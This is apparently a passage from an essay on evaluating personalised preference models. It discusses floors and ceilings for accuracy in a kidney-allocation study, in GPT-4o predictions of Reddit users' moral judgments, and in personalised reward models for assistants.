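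The neural network's 82.4% is harder to interpret, because the experiment has neither a ceiling nor a proper floor. Dickerson and colleagues take the result to show that 20 examples contain enough information for personalisation in principle. But the network could also have learned priorities that most people share, such as favouring a patient who drinks less. Each person saw a different set of randomly generated patients, so there is no most common answer to each question that could serve as a floor. The floor would have to be the score of a model trained on other people's choices. The network's gain from personalisation would be about two points if that model scored 80%, and about 17 if it scored 65%.

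*SOLAR* (2025) uses GPT-4o to predict how individual Reddit users will judge other people's behaviour, based on what they have written before. Two of the users call behaviour unacceptable less than 8% of the time, so always predicting "acceptable" would match more than 92% of their verdicts. The study therefore uses macro F1, which scores each verdict separately and averages the two scores. For a user with 8% "unacceptable" verdicts, the constant prediction would score 0.96 on "acceptable" and 0 on "unacceptable", for an average of 0.48.

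This avoids rewarding a model for learning only that someone is lenient. A floor is still needed, and it would be the verdict most other users gave on the same behaviour. Setting a ceiling would also require the same users to judge the same cases again.

### Assistants that learn one user's taste

To train an assistant, developers often show people two replies to the same request and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The kidney researchers used the same standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, for choices between patients:

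probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A shared model gives a reply the same score for every user, while a personalised model adjusts the scores to one user, for example by scoring short replies higher if her earlier choices suggest she likes them.

Two users rarely see the same pair of replies, so the baseline is again a shared model trained on other people's choices. It is tested on the same held-out choices as the personalised model. A shared model can already learn, for example, that most people prefer a clear, correct reply to a confused, wrong one.

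The shared and personalised models should otherwise be alike, unlike those in the study by Keswani and colleagues. Giving the personalised model another user's history is a useful check. If its predictions are just as accurate, the gain came from something other than knowledge of the user, such as extra training.

The size of the gain also depends on which pairs the test includes. In the kidney study, personal information could not add anything on three of the repeated choices but could add up to 24 points on the other three. A personalisation method would look useless on a benchmark where one reply in each pair is obviously better, but the same method could look impressive on close calls.

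If every user judges each pair only once, a benchmark can't establish a ceiling on accuracy, however many users it has. Suppose a shared model matches 68% of users' choices and a personalised one matches 71%. If users would repeat 74% of their choices when asked again, the best possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%, and the personalised model has closed between a fifth and a half of the gap between the shared model and that ceiling. If they would repeat 95%, it has closed only about a tenth.

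Disagreements between users don't show that their tastes differ, either. If two users have exactly the same taste and each prefers the first reply in every pair with probability 0.8, they will still disagree on 32% of pairs, the same rate at which each would disagree with her own earlier choices. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence of personal taste. If a personalised model does no better than the shared one, users may have similar tastes, their choices may be too erratic for a model to learn their tastes, or the method may be poor.

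The model's own probabilities can't replace repeated choices, because they can be equally accurate whether users are nearly indifferent or certain. Suppose the model gives one reply a 60% chance on each of 100 pairs, and users choose that reply 60 times. If the users are close to indifferent, they might repeat only 52% of their choices, and no model could do better than 60%. If they are certain of every choice for reasons the model hasn't learned, they would repeat them all, and a better model could reach 100%.

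Estimating an average ceiling would take few extra choices from each user. If 500 users each judged two pairs again some days later, with the replies in the opposite order, the 1,000 repeats would give average retest agreement to within about 1.3 points (one standard error, if agreement is around 80%). A separate ceiling for each user would need far more repeats per person. Even 20 repeated pairs from one user would leave a standard error of about nine points, which is larger than many of the gains a personalised model could plausibly achieve.
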